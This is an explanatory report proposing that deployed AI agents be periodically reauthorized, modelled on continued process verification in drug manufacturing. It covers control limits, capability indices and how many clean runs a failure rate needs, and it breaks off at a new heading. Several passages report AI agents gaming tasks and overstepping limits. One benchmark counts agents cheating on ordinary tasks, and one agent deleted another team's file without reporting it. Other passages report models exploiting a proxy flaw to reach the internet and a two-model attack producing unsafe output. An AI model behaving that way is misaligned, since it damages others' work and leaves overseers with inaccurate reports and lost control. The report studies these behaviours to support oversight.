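# Periodic Reauthorization of Deployed AI Agents, Modeled on Continued Process Verification in Drug Manufacturing

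## What it means to renew an AI agent's approval

In periodic reauthorization, the people responsible for an AI agent regularly decide, on current evidence, whether to renew, narrow or withdraw its approval. The idea is modeled on continued process verification (CPV), the third stage of process validation in US drug manufacturing. For as long as a company makes a drug, it collects and analyzes production data to check that the manufacturing process remains under control. Applying the same discipline to AI agents is a proposal by analogy, and no AI company runs such a scheme under this name.

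Renewing an AI agent's approval requires a reason to let it keep running well after it passed its release tests, for example six months later. The old test results still provide some evidence as long as the agent resembles the one the testers saw, but it is hard to know how long that resemblance will last.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruiting firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches from March to August 2026, on matters such as delays, interruptions and frozen video. The firm released three changes to the agent's behavior in those months. But the largest single jump in the scores, an improvement, came around June 1, seven weeks after the most recent release, and nothing in the change log explains it. From the size of such unexplained movements,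 Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, micro1 could no longer tell whether the scores had changed by as much as they did around its biggest release. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks.

### The agent is more than the model

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, together with its instructions, tools and permissions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the agent (the model plus memory, tools and a control loop) and the deployed system, in which agents work with human operators inside an organization. An approval that covered only the model would leave out most of what determines behavior in use.

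It would also miss failures that arise between components. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, gives the example of an agent that ranks hospitals as clinical trial sites. One component reads the trial protocol correctly and another retrieves the right enrollment history, but the hand-off between them omits each site's current capacity. The resulting ranking is plausible but misleading.

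Even if nobody touches the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, a good deal else can change:

- Developers edit the instructions. If the firm keeps its prompts in tables outside the code repository, the release log will not show the edit.
- A tool starts returning something different, because its supplier altered it or because the documents behind a search tool are new.
- Someone widens the permissions, for instance from reading a database to writing in it.
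- The memory fills up. Richard and colleagues describe a surveillance agent that hands its picture of the sea from one watch officer to the next and passes on its own earlier inferences mixed in with the observations. The software version stays the same throughout.
- The provider alters the serving software, the programs that run the model and route requests to it. (A provider can also swap the model itself behind an unchanged name, and the customer may not notice.)
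- The users change. Between March and May 2026, software and engineering jobs grew from 17% to 27% of micro1's interviews.
- Other agents join the work. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time.

Good record-keeping catches some of these changes, but it helps little with changes in memory or users, or with a supplier's unannounced update. The grounds for trusting an agent can also disappear without any change to the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose owner tested it under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, so the old evidence no longer applies to the conditions in which the agent trades.

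### The approved envelope

An agent's approved envelope is the set of uses, permissions and maximum failure rates within which its owner has approved it to operate. Developers of self-driving cars use a related concept, the operational design domain, which lists the roads, weather and speeds they designed the car for. Richard and colleagues suggest defining such a domain for agents, but warn that a contested military setting is much harder to describe in advance than a class of road.

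Permissions and failure rates are different kinds of limits and have to be checked differently. The owner of an agent that handles refunds may permit refunds of up to $100 and forbid any change to a customer's bank details. Software outside the model can enforce these permissions by blocking any action that violates them. The owner may also set a behavioral limit, such as requiring that no more than one refund in 200 go to a customer who does not qualify. The software can't enforce this limit, because a mistaken $40 refund looks the same to it as a correct one. Instead, a person or another model has to grade a sample of completed cases.

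Neither kind of limit is as firm as it looks. Burugupalli and colleagues want risk ratings to reflect what an agent could plausibly reach if a control failed, citing an OpenAI security test in which models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal proxy server and reached the internet. Behavioral limits depend on the grader. Two of micro1's reviewers scored the same batches of interviews 0.79 standard deviations apart. When the stricter one joined in May, the raw averages flattened, which hid a real improvement.

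Each kind of failure also needs its own limit, because an owner who watches only the average score can miss a rise in critical failures. Around micro1's April release, the overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, while the share of interviews with a critical failure, such as a dropped session, rose by 4.7 percentage points. A fault in the recording system may account for part of that increase.

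### Control limits and specification limits

In the drug industry, validation means gathering evidence that a process can consistently deliver acceptable results, not just that it did so once. Drift, a gradual change in inputs or behavior away from what the owner approved, undermines that evidence. Changes are not always gradual, however. Zara's overall score moved in a few steps, and once Zhang and Esposito excluded those steps, the remaining data were consistent with no movement.

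Detecting a change in a process requires knowing how much the process varies when nothing has changed. Statisticians call this built-in variation common-cause variation. Agents have plenty of it, since the same model can take a different route each time it runs the same task. Special-cause variation has a traceable source, such as a worn machine part or a tool that has begun to return dates in another format. The response to a special cause is to find and remove it, but reducing common-cause variation requires redesigning the process.

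A control limit marks the boundary of expected variation, calculated from the process's past data, usually as the mean plus or minus three standard deviations. If the measurements follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, only about 3 in 1,000 will fall outside those limits by chance, so a point beyond them is worth investigating. A specification limit marks the boundary of acceptable results and depends on what the user needs, so it may not match the control limit.

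*State of Control Over the Lifecycle and Process Validation*, a set of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) slides by McNally, plots a process whose control limits are wider than its specification of 95 to 105. The measurements average 100.96, and consecutive measurements differ by 4.44 on average. Dividing 4.44 by 1.128, a standard conversion factor, gives a standard deviation of about 3.94. The control limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, at 89.16 and 112.77.

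This process is stable, and it is also unacceptable. If its measurements are normally distributed, about 22% of them miss the specification. Looking for a special cause would be a waste of time, because there is none to find. Shifting the average to exactly 100 would hardly help either: about 20% would still miss. The manufacturer has to make the process less variable. (Manufacturers often condense the comparison between spread and specification into one number, the capability index.)

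An agent can be in the same position. Suppose the refund agent pays unqualified customers in 3% of cases, week after week, against a limit of 0.5%. A chart of its error rate would show nothing unusual, but the agent should not be running. If the rate instead stays at 0.1% for months and then climbs to 0.4%, the agent is still within its limit, but something has changed, and last quarter's results are now a poor guide to next quarter's. A renewal decision therefore needs to compare the error rate with both the limit and the agent's own past rate.

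The three-standard-deviation rule is less reliable for agents than for tablets because it works best when measurements are nearly independent. An agent with memory can carry a mistake from one case into later ones, and users adapt to what it did before. Errors linked in this way can make the calculated uncertainty too small.

### When to hold a review

One option is to renew approval on a fixed schedule. US federal agencies had to reauthorize their computer systems every three years under a rule that was 14 years old in 2014. That year, GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* reported on official guidance for moving to continuous assessment. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the later federal standard, agencies can use "ongoing authorization", in which either the passage of time or an event prompts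 a new decision. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a practical guide, advises officials to set a review frequency instead of an expiry date.

Three years would be far too long for an agent like Zara. Zhang and Esposito show how an owner could work out a better interval. Let *q* be the variance of the agent's unexplained movement in one week. If the owner's estimate of the agent's reliability has variance *P* just after an evaluation, then *s* weeks later it has variance *P* + *qs*. For Zara the unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, so the owner's uncertainty grew to 0.18 after four weeks and 0.25 after eight. It passed 0.20, the size of the change around the April release, at about week five. When each evaluation is precise enough that drift is the main source of uncertainty, the cheapest interval between evaluations is approximately

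*h* = √(2*c* / *κq*)

where *c* is the cost of one evaluation and *κ* measures how costly it is to be wrong about the agent. An agent that drifts with four times the variance needs evaluating twice as often. Zhang and Esposito could not compute the best interval for micro1, because they did not know *c* or *κ*.

A second option is to reassess an agent when a predefined event, or trigger, occurs. Burugupalli and colleagues would reopen validation after any material change to an agent's data sources, model, prompts, tools, permissions or intended use. This puts effort where change is most likely, but somebody has to notice the change and declare it. The surveillance agent with the growing memory would never set off such a trigger. Richard and colleagues discuss a remedy in which a frozen copy of the approved agent is kept and periodically run on a sample of live inputs to see how far the working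 agent has moved away from it. A change in behavior then triggers reassessment, whether or not anyone declared a change to the system.

The remaining option is to monitor the agent continuously. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general method, in which software scores every interaction, updates a running statistic and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces falsealarms but slows detection. An alarm might lead to human review, a switch to a fallback or the suspension of one feature. *MI9* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents while they run, includes a version that compares recent response times and resource use with a baseline and allows for legitimate changes in an agent's goals. Continuous monitoring suits things software can score easily, such as response time, but often not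 judgments such as whether a customer deserved a refund.

McNally distinguishes continued process verification from "continuous process verification", a different approach to validation in which the manufacturer monitors and evaluates performance all the time. An agent's owner could use alarms and triggers between reviews and still hold reviews on fixed dates, which would catch a slow change that set off neither.

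A fixed date also forces someone to decide. Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluation has no value if the result does not affect what the owner does. At micro1, reviewers produced findings roughly every two weeks, while the production agent changed three times in five months. No entry in the change log cites a finding as the reason, so it is unclear from the log whether findings prompted any of the changes.

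### The nearest existing proposals

Several people have proposed parts of this scheme, most of them in 2026. Shajari's vocabulary is the closest, with "reauthorization events" and an "effective-authority envelope" that shrinks or grows as the evidence changes. Shajari's system controls permissions for single actions. For example, if an agent gets clearance for a trade and new evidence lowers its trading limit while the order is queued, a gateway rejects the order and requires a new clearance. The system sets no maximum failure rates, and Shajari has tested it only on simulated trading.

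Richard and colleagues make the best general argument for renewal. They call the decision to field an agent "a continuing act" and want evidence to have expiry conditions and a named owner. Burugupalli and colleagues, whose affiliations include AstraZeneca and the clinical research company IQVIA, are closest to the drug industry, though their framework covers clinical development, not manufacturing. They multiply a score for the agent's autonomy by factors for reversibility, transparency and effect on patients. The product determines how much testing and monitoring the agent needs. They acknowledge that the numbers are illustrative, and a slightly different set of factors moves an agent for analyzing disease patterns from high risk, with a score of 10, to moderate.

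*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that outside bodies certify how autonomously an agent behaves, with a faster review after minor updates. A writer who helped set up the US government's AI safety work has already drawn a comparison with manufacturing. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, the writer argues that testing of frontier models resembles inspecting a silicon wafer only at the end of the production line, whereas chip makers learned to measure at every step.

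None of these proposals applies continued process verification to agents. Xie and *MI9* use control-chart statistics to raise alarms, not to renew an approval. Anthropic's recurring Risk Reports are a partial precedent, though they concern the company's models more than any one deployed agent. Drug makers already set limits in advance, sample routine production, and have to act on the results if they want to keep selling the product.

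## How drug makers show that a process stays in control

Drug makers used to validate a process once, before the product went on sale, usually by making three good batches. The FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) called for enough runs to show that the results were repeatable and to measure how much they varied, but it did not specify three. A later FDA guide for inspectors, *Oral Solid Dosage Forms Pre/Post Approval Issues* (1994), set the minimum at three, and much of the industry treated three as the requirement.

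Three passing batches are weak evidence that a process is in control. If one batch in ten fails, three in a row will pass 73% of the time. A manufacturer that counted only passes and failures would need 59 passes in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one batch in 20 fails. Measurements within each batch add information, but three batches from the same month may share a delivery of raw material, a crew and the weather.

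In January 2011 the FDA replaced the guideline. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) treats validation as work that continues for as long as the company makes the product, in three stages:

- In process design, the company develops the recipe and learns which ingredients and settings affect the product.
- In process qualification, it checks the plant and equipment, then makes commercial batches with its usual staff and procedures. A written protocol sets the tests and pass criteria beforehand. The company has to finish this stage before it sells the drug, with rare exceptions such as medicines in short supply.
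- In continued process verification, it uses production data to show that the process remains in a state of control, meaning that its controls still reliably assure its performance and the quality of the product.

The guidance lets manufacturers decide how many qualification batches to make. Many countries still expect three, according to a review by a team at the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry body (*FDA's 2011 Process Validation Guidance*, 2024). The team adds that companies often do extra design work to avoid needing more than three.

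The guidance is not binding, but process validation is a legal requirement. US law treats a drug as adulterated if the company does not follow good manufacturing practice, so a company can break the law even if its tablets pass every test. Testing the finished product is not enough because, as the FDA explained in 1987, some tests are not very sensitive, some destroy the item, and some variations that matter to patients do not show up in testing.

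### Choosing what to measure

A manufacturer tracks quality attributes, such as a tablet's strength, and process parameters, such as the mixing time. Under the 2011 guidance, the manufacturer should judge the risk of each on a continuous scale instead of labeling it critical or non-critical. It should control the riskier ones more tightly and revise its judgment as it learns more. McNally lists the places where variation can enter: materials, equipment, procedures, environment, operators and the measuring system.

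A case in the FDA's 1994 guide shows why these judgments need revising. A company's application allowed a wide range of particle sizes for its drug, on the grounds that size did not affect how the tablet dissolved or how the body absorbed the drug. A review of the company's manufacturing then found that particle size strongly affected how evenly the drug was spread among the tablets, and the company had to narrow the range. The guide also cites a court ruling that companies cannot rely on an approved application if the process it describes does not work.

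Some attributes are hard to measure. A laboratory cannot easily confirm that a product contains no virus, for example, because a small sample may miss it. In such cases the FDA wants manufacturers to pay special attention to operating limits and to checks during the process. An agent's owner could similarly withhold a permission whose misuse would be hard to detect afterwards.

### Setting limits from the data

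A manufacturer that has just started selling a drug has few commercial batches and only a rough idea of how much they normally vary. The FDA therefore recommends continuing to sample at the heavier level used during process qualification until the data support a sound estimate of variability, and only then moving to a routine level. It does not say how many batches that takes, which depends on production volume, the complexity of the process and experience with similar products.

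A hypothetical tablet must contain between 95% and 105% of its labeled dose. After ten batches, the batch averages have a mean of 100.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which puts the control limits at 98.2 and 101.8. Ten batches give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, with a standard error of about 24% of the true value. After 30 batches, the standard error falls to about 13%. The mean is now 100.2 and the standard deviation 0.8, so the control limits move to 97.8 and 102.6, while the specification stays at 95 to 105.

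A chart of batch averages can hide a bad batch. Two batches may both average 100% of the labeled dose, while the tablets in one range from 98% to 102% and those in the other from 85% to 115%. The FDA therefore expects manufacturers to examine variation within batches as well as between them. Even then, a good result supports only a probable conclusion about the whole batch. McNally warns that when a sample passes a pharmacopeia test, the official test for a medicine, the manufacturer cannot assume that all the untested tablets would pass too.

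The FDA recommends that a statistician, or someone with adequate training in process control, design the data collection and analysis. The company's quality unit, which can approve or reject the company's work, reviews the results and should meet regularly with production staff to discuss them. It also looks at complaints, reports of side effects and what operators have noticed on the line. McNally considers such feedback valuable but late, since by then the company can no longer improve the product in question.

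### The annual review

US regulations also require companies to review each drug at least once a year. Under *§ 211.180 General requirements*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the review must cover a representative number of batches, including rejected ones, along with complaints, recalls, returned products and investigations. A company that reviewed only the batches it shipped would get too favorable a picture of its process.

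The annual review is the closest US drug makers come to a scheduled renewal. In it, the company must determine whether its specifications, manufacturing procedures or controls need to change. If they do not, the company carries on, and its existing approval does not lapse without a new signature. An agent's owner who copied the annual review would have to add a decision on whether to renew the agent's authorization.

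One advantage of verification, Pazhayattil argues in *Continued Process Verification*, is that companies look at their data more often than the annual review requires, so they can detect drift before a batch fails.

### What happens after a signal

Suppose a batch of the invented tablet comes out at 94.6%, which is outside its specification. eCFR's *§ 211.165 Testing and release for distribution* requires a laboratory to check every batch against the final specifications before release, and the company must reject any that fail. The company therefore cannot sell this batch as it stands, and it also opens a formal investigation.

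A batch at 97.1% is a different matter. It meets the specification but falls below the lower control limit of 97.8%. Pazhayattil belongs to a group at the Parenteral Drug Association, an industry body, that calls such results "yellow flags". (American Pharmaceutical Review's *A Structured Framework for Translating Stage 3b Data Signals into Actionable Intelligence* uses "red flag" for results outside specification.) Pazhayattil's group proposes three responses, depending on the cause:

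- An isolated event outside the process may explain the result, such as a power cut that stopped the tablet press halfway through the batch. The company records the explanation, and has little reason to change the process.
- The result may be common-cause variation, in which case the company may be justified in recalculating its control limits. A batch at 102.0% would have raised a flag under the limits from the first ten batches, but 30 batches show that it is ordinary.
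- The result may have a special cause within the process, for example a new supplier's powder that flows less evenly. The company then investigates, finds the root cause and corrects it, and may also change its controls.

Recalculating the limits is the easiest of these to abuse. If a process slowly gets worse and the company keeps updating the limits from recent batches, the chart will still look normal. The company needs evidence that the old limits were wrong, not just that new results fall outside them. The specification gives some protection because it does not move with the data, but a process can get much worse before it fails the specification.

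The group tried its decision trees on examples from both biological and conventional drugs. The trees require enough data for a meaningful statistical test, so a company with only a few batches has to examine each signal more closely. Pazhayattil also notes that regulators have issued no guidance on how to respond to these signals, so the three responses are an industry convention.

### Why not investigate everything?

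The 2011 guidance tells manufacturers to "guard against overreaction to individual events" as well as against missing real changes. A company that charts 30 attributes over 100 batches a year plots 3,000 points, and about eight will fall outside the control limits by chance even if nothing has changed. Many companies add rules that look for patterns, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average. These rules catch small shifts sooner but also produce more false alarms. In a stable process, any given eight consecutive points have a 1 in 128 chance of falling on the same side of the average.

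False alarms waste time, and responding to them can make the product worse. If operators adjust the press after every batch by the amount that batch missed its target, each new batch has its own random error plus the reverse of the previous batch's error. This doubles the variance compared with leaving the press alone, and raises the standard deviation in the tablet example from 0.8 to 1.1.

Some signals are real but harmless. ISPE's *Embrace Special Cause Variation During Continued Process Verification (CPV)* discusses patterns that arise when ordinary sources of variation do not occur at random. For instance, a company might use one delivery of raw material for ten batches and then switch to the next. If the deliveries differ slightly, the chart will show a step that looks like a special cause, even though both deliveries are acceptable and the company expected the difference.

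For these reasons, a signal does not usually lead straight to a formal investigation. ISPE's *Continued Process Verification (CPV) Signal Responses in Biopharma* describes verification as a way of keeping a process under control within its specification, and reserves escalation for signals whose risk justifies it. Someone still has to assess each signal and record why it did or did not matter, because otherwise a real change could be dismissed as a false alarm.

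### Revalidation and change control

A manufacturer that knows something has changed can act before a signal appears. The 1987 guideline called for revalidation after any change in packaging, formulation, equipment or process that could affect the product, and after any change in the product's characteristics. When a raw material came from a new supplier, the manufacturer was expected to check it for subtle differences, and an adverse difference was a reason to revalidate. The guideline also recommended tests that give a measurement instead of just a pass or fail, because measurements can show a process drifting while its results are still within specification.

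The amount of new testing depended on the change. A company had to consider whether a change in one step could affect others, but it did not have to start over. The FDA suggested naming people to review changes and decide when revalidation was necessary.

Under the 2011 guidance, a company that wants to change its process must document the change, the reasons for it and a plan for making it, and its quality unit must approve the change beforehand. A change that could affect quality may send the process back to design or qualification. The company must also notify the FDA before making some changes.

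The European Commission sets out similar change control in *Annex 15* (2015), the part of its good manufacturing practice guidelines that covers validation. It also asks companies to check afterwards, where appropriate, that a change worked. A manufacturer can reduce the number of formal changes by registering a "design space", a range of combinations of materials and settings that it has shown to give acceptable quality. Moving within this range does not count as a change, but leaving it does and would normally require regulatory approval. An agent's approved envelope could work similarly if its owner had tested tools and permissions in combination, not just separately.

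### The EU's move away from routine revalidation

Annex 15 also shows that ongoing verification can replace scheduled revalidation once a company has continuous data. Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen (2014), a German state inspectorate, compared the 2001 version with the draft of its replacement. The 2001 section on process validation covered new processes, modified processes and "re-validation". The draft replaced "re-validation" with "ongoing process verification", the EU's name for continued process verification, and the final text kept the new wording.

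A manufacturer now monitors product quality throughout the product's life, under an approved protocol, and reports the results. These results support the product's validated status in a periodic Product Quality Review. The annex specifically asks companies to consider small changes that accumulate over time, and to review how much verification they do and how often. Three consecutive batches can still be enough for the initial validation, though the company may have to supplement them with data from later ones. (The EMA, the EU's medicines agency, is now revising the annex, and a draft Annex 22 would cover AI models in drug manufacturing.)

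Companies must still make periodic checks in two areas. They must evaluate equipment, facilities and utilities such as water systems at an appropriate frequency, and if they requalify these at fixed intervals, they must justify the interval. They must also confirm at a justified frequency that manual cleaning of equipment still works. The annex lists operators among the factors that can make cleaning vary, and people do not repeat a procedure as exactly as a machine does.

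Manual cleaning is arguably a better model for an AI agent than the tablet press. Agents also vary from run to run, and a record that an agent completed a task does not show that it did the task well. This is another reason to keep scheduled checks alongside continuous monitoring.

### How well it works in practice

Drug makers that the FDA criticizes over process validation often have no continued verification program. *Lifecycle-Based Process Validation Emphasizes the Need for Continued Process Verification* (*Pharmaceutical Technology*, 2018, co-written by Pazhayattil) examined 85 FDA warning letters from 2017 and 2018. The FDA criticized process validation in 34 of them, 29 of which concerned plants making finished drugs. The most common problem at those plants, cited in 17 letters, was the lack of a continued verification program to identify sources of variability. In eight letters,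 the FDA said the manufacturer had not done the qualification studies that should come before sale.

These figures show that regulators treat a missing program as a violation even though the 2011 guidance is not binding. The figures are old, and they do not show how common the problem is across the industry, because the FDA sends warning letters to companies where it has found serious violations. *FDA Warning Letter for both missing Process and Cleaning Validation* describes a contract manufacturer that lacked much more than this program. It had validated neither its processes nor its cleaning, and it never replied to the inspectors' findings. The FDA then demanded a detailed summary of how the company would keep its processes in a state of control throughout each product's life.

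The ISPE team reports from its members' experience that some companies do only as much continued process verification as compliance requires, because they think more would take too many resources. These companies collect the data but miss most of the benefits, such as finding problems early and improving the process. The reviews of micro1's interview agent may have had the same weakness.

Other companies try to chart every result and end up with more data than they can manage. The ISPE team says this happens because they skipped the design stage and so do not know which materials and settings affect quality. The FDA suggests that companies making older drugs begin with verification, but many have little design knowledge to guide it. The owner of an agent already in use could face the same difficulty, with plenty of logs but no earlier experiments to show which changes in them matter.

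Expertise is also scarce: in the ISPE team's experience, few people are experts in both statistics and the manufacturing process. Some inspectors are also still learning to judge these programs. Companies that misuse statistics can be falsely reassured, for example by a good capability index for a process they have not shown to be stable. Even so, the team considers verification the most fully adopted part of the 2011 approach, and says that companies with mature programs use the results to make their manufacturing more reliable.

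### What makes the method possible

Verification starts from the manufacturer's master production record, which specifies the ingredients, steps and operating limits, so staff can tell when a batch departs from them. An agent's instructions specify much less. They may state only the goal, such as resolving a customer's complaint, and leave the agent to choose the steps, so a new sequence of steps may be a fault or just another good way of doing the job.

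The manufacturer also repeats the same recipe, so the 30 batches in the tablet example can share one chart. Results from an agent that handled 30 different requests would not be comparable unless its owner first sorted the requests by kind of task. Even then, a change in the mix of tasks could look like a change in the agent.

A laboratory can measure an attribute such as a tablet's strength with a method that the company has already validated, and the specification defines which results are acceptable. Many of an agent's failures have no comparable measurement method, so a grader has to judge them, and the owner has to check the grader's judgments before using them to set limits.

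Finally, the quality unit can hold a batch in a warehouse until the laboratory has finished testing it, and if the batch fails, the unit can stop it from reaching patients. An agent's actions, by contrast, often take effect at once. Its owner can hold some actions for approval, such as large payments. For the rest, if a check finds a problem, the owner can only stop the agent from doing more damage.

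## Measuring the margin inside the limits, for tablets and for agents

Two batches of tablets, one averaging 100% of the labeled dose and the other 104.9%, both pass a specification of 95% to 105%, but the second leaves its manufacturer almost no room for error. Manufacturers measure this room with capability indices, which compare the distance from the process average to a specification limit with the spread of the process. An agent's owner could use a similar index at renewal to see how close the agent has come to exceeding its limits.

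### Cp, Cpk and Ppk

The simplest index, Cp, divides the width of the specification by six standard deviations of the process:

*Cp* = (*U* − *L*) / 6*σ*

Here *U* and *L* are the upper and lower specification limits, and *σ* is the standard deviation. Cp ignores the mean, so a process could have an excellent Cp and still turn out nothing but rejects. Cpk corrects this by using the distance from the mean, *μ*, to the nearer limit:

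*Cpk* = min(*U* − *μ*, *μ* − *L*) / 3*σ*

The stable but unacceptable process in McNally's slides, with a mean of 100.96 and a standard deviation of 3.94, has a Cp of 0.42 and a Cpk of 0.34.

The hypothetical tablet whose 30 batches had a mean of 100.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 has a much better Cpk of 2.0. Suppose that a year later the latest 30 batches have a mean of 100.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The upper limit is the nearer one, so Cpk is (105 − 100.6) / (3 × 1.1), or 1.33. No batch has failed, but the margin, as measured by Cpk, has shrunk by a third.

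Ppk has the same formula as Cpk but uses the standard deviation of all the results together, while Cpk uses short-term variation, which a company might estimate from the differences between consecutive batches. (*Statistical details for capability indices for normal distributions*, from the manual for the statistics program JMP, calls the two "overall" and "within" sigma.) If the company uses each delivery of raw material for ten batches, most consecutive batches share a delivery, so the differences between them don't reflect the variation between deliveries. With a short-term standard deviation of 1.1 and an overall one of 1.4, Cpk would be 1.33 and Ppk only 1.05. A gap like that suggests that the process is also varying over periods longer than the time from one batch to the next.

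### Where the target of 1.33 comes from

Many companies treat 1.33 as the lowest acceptable index. If the measurements are normally distributed, that corresponds to about 6 failures per 100,000, according to JMP's *Statistical details for capability analysis*. This figure counts failures beyond both limits of a centered process. An index of 1.33 puts the nearer limit four standard deviations from the mean, with about 3.2 results per 100,000 beyond it. An index of 1.0 puts that limit at three standard deviations, with about 135 per 100,000 beyond it.

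The higher target is also a precaution against bad luck in sampling. As Quality Magazine explains, it partly reflects a realization that sampling error can make an estimated index too optimistic. The size of that error is easy to approximate. Formulas from NIST's engineering statistics handbook and OriginLab's *Algorithm for Capability Analysis* lead to this 95% interval for an index estimated from *n* results:

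*Cpk* ± 1.96 × √(1/(9*n*) + *Cpk*²/(2(*n* − 1)))

For the tablet, with an index of 1.33 from 30 batches, the interval runs from 0.97 to 1.70. About one batch in 550 would exceed the upper limit if the true index were 0.97, and fewer than one in five million if it were 1.70. So 30 batches leave the failure rate uncertain by a factor of about 10,000. To be 95% confident that the true index is at least 1.33, the company would need an estimate of about 1.72 from 30 batches. With 300 batches, an estimate of 1.33 would have an interval from 1.22 to 1.45.

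### What the index assumes

The index describes future production only if the process is stable. Michel Baudin's blog (2023) traces the term "process capability" to a 1956 Western Electric handbook, where it meant the natural behavior of a process after engineers had eliminated unnatural disturbances. The handbook had no capability indices. The indices that came later are convenient, but they are easy to calculate without removing the disturbances first.

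Suppose the mean strength of a tablet climbs steadily from 99% to 102% over a year, with a short-term standard deviation of 0.5. Cpk for the year is 3.0 and Ppk is 1.5, both well above the target. If the climb continues at the same rate, half the batches will be failing by the end of the next year. A control chart would show the climb at once, so a company should look at the chart before it calculates an index.

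Misusing the index can also get a company into trouble with regulators. US rules require manufacturers to base in-process limits on suitable statistics, and FDA inspectors may cite a company that uses a good Cpk to explain away failed batches. Before relying on Cpk, the company has to show that the process is stable and that it understands how the measurements are distributed.

The distribution matters because an index estimates the extremes from the middle of the data. The figure of 32 per million assumes a normal distribution. If the tablet's measurements had the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails, such as those of Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, about 1,800 per million would exceed the upper limit. Thirty batches are too few to tell these two distributions apart reliably.

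Finally, the samples have to represent what the company wants to know about. The index of 1.33 describes batch averages. If the tablets within each batch vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard deviation across all tablets is about 1.9, and the index for individual tablets is only 0.79. An agent's owner must similarly choose whether to judge single actions, whole cases or a customer's entire history with the agent.

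### Converting failure rates into an index

A laboratory measures a tablet's strength on a scale, but a grader usually records only whether an agent's run passed or failed. One can still calculate an index by working backward. In a normal process with a single specification limit, the failure rate determines how many standard deviations separate the mean from the limit. Dividing that number by three gives the index, so an agent that fails in a share *p* of its runs has an index of

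Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*) / 3

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, 2.5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, so a failure rate of 2.5% gives an index of 0.65.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, has suitable data. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that an agent counted as cheating if it interfered with the scoring, met the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, or overstepped the limits of its task. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using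 and finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, for an index of 0.80. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, for an index of 0.58. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, for an index of −0.11; the index is negative for any agent that fails more than half the time. All three indexes are far below what would be acceptable for a tablet press. But a scenario written to reveal cheating probably offers more opportunities to cheat than ordinary work does, so these rates are not estimates of how often the agents would cheat for a typical customer.

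The rates are also less precise than they look. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a published confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, and the model's index could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.75.

Other testers count cheating differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses another AI model to find the cases and treats its rates as lower bounds, since that model may miss some. NIST likewise presents its counts as what its review tool detected, not as a claim about how any model behaves in general. Because the definitions differ, an owner can't check a limit set under one with a rate measured under another.

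### How many clean runs are enough?

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent runs, the probability that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. This result is called the "rule of three", and it means that after *n* independent runs without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The drug maker's figure of 59 passes in a row comes from the same calculation.

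| Failure rate to rule out | Equivalent index | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55 | about 60 |
| 1% | 0.78 | about 300 |
| 0.5% | 0.86 | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 1.03 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.24 | about 30,000 |
| 0.0032% | 1.33 | about 95,000 |

Matching the drug industry's usual target would therefore require about 95,000 runs without a failure. At 100 graded runs a day, those would take more than two and a half years. Zhang and Esposito estimated that the evidence on micro1's interview agent went out of date in about five weeks. Even if all 2,611 interviews they studied had been faultless, that result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 0.11%.

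Thirty batches were enough to reach an estimate of 1.33 for the tablet, because each measurement shows how far the batch was from failing. The company then relies on the normal curve to estimate the rate of failures it has not seen. A pass/fail record doesn't show near misses, so the agent's owner has to observe actual failures or make enough runs to show that they are rare. The conversion formula doesn't help, because it applies a normal curve only after the failures have been counted.

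Limits that ordinary businesses might set take fewer runs to verify. The refund agent, which may pay unqualified customers in no more than 0.5% of cases, needs about 600 runs without an error to show with 95% confidence that it meets its limit. But an agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, would fail this test 45% of the time. The owner could instead grade about 1,260 cases and allow up to two errors, which gives the same confidence and lets the better agent pass 87% of the time. The owner must choose the number of cases and the number of permitted errors before looking at the results.

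If the owner recalculates the bound every morning and stops as soon as it drops below the limit, the chance of approving a bad agent rises above 5%. Xie raises this problem for deployed language models and suggests "anytime-valid" methods, whose guarantee holds however often someone checks. These methods usually need more data than a single test on a planned date.

### Failures that differ in severity

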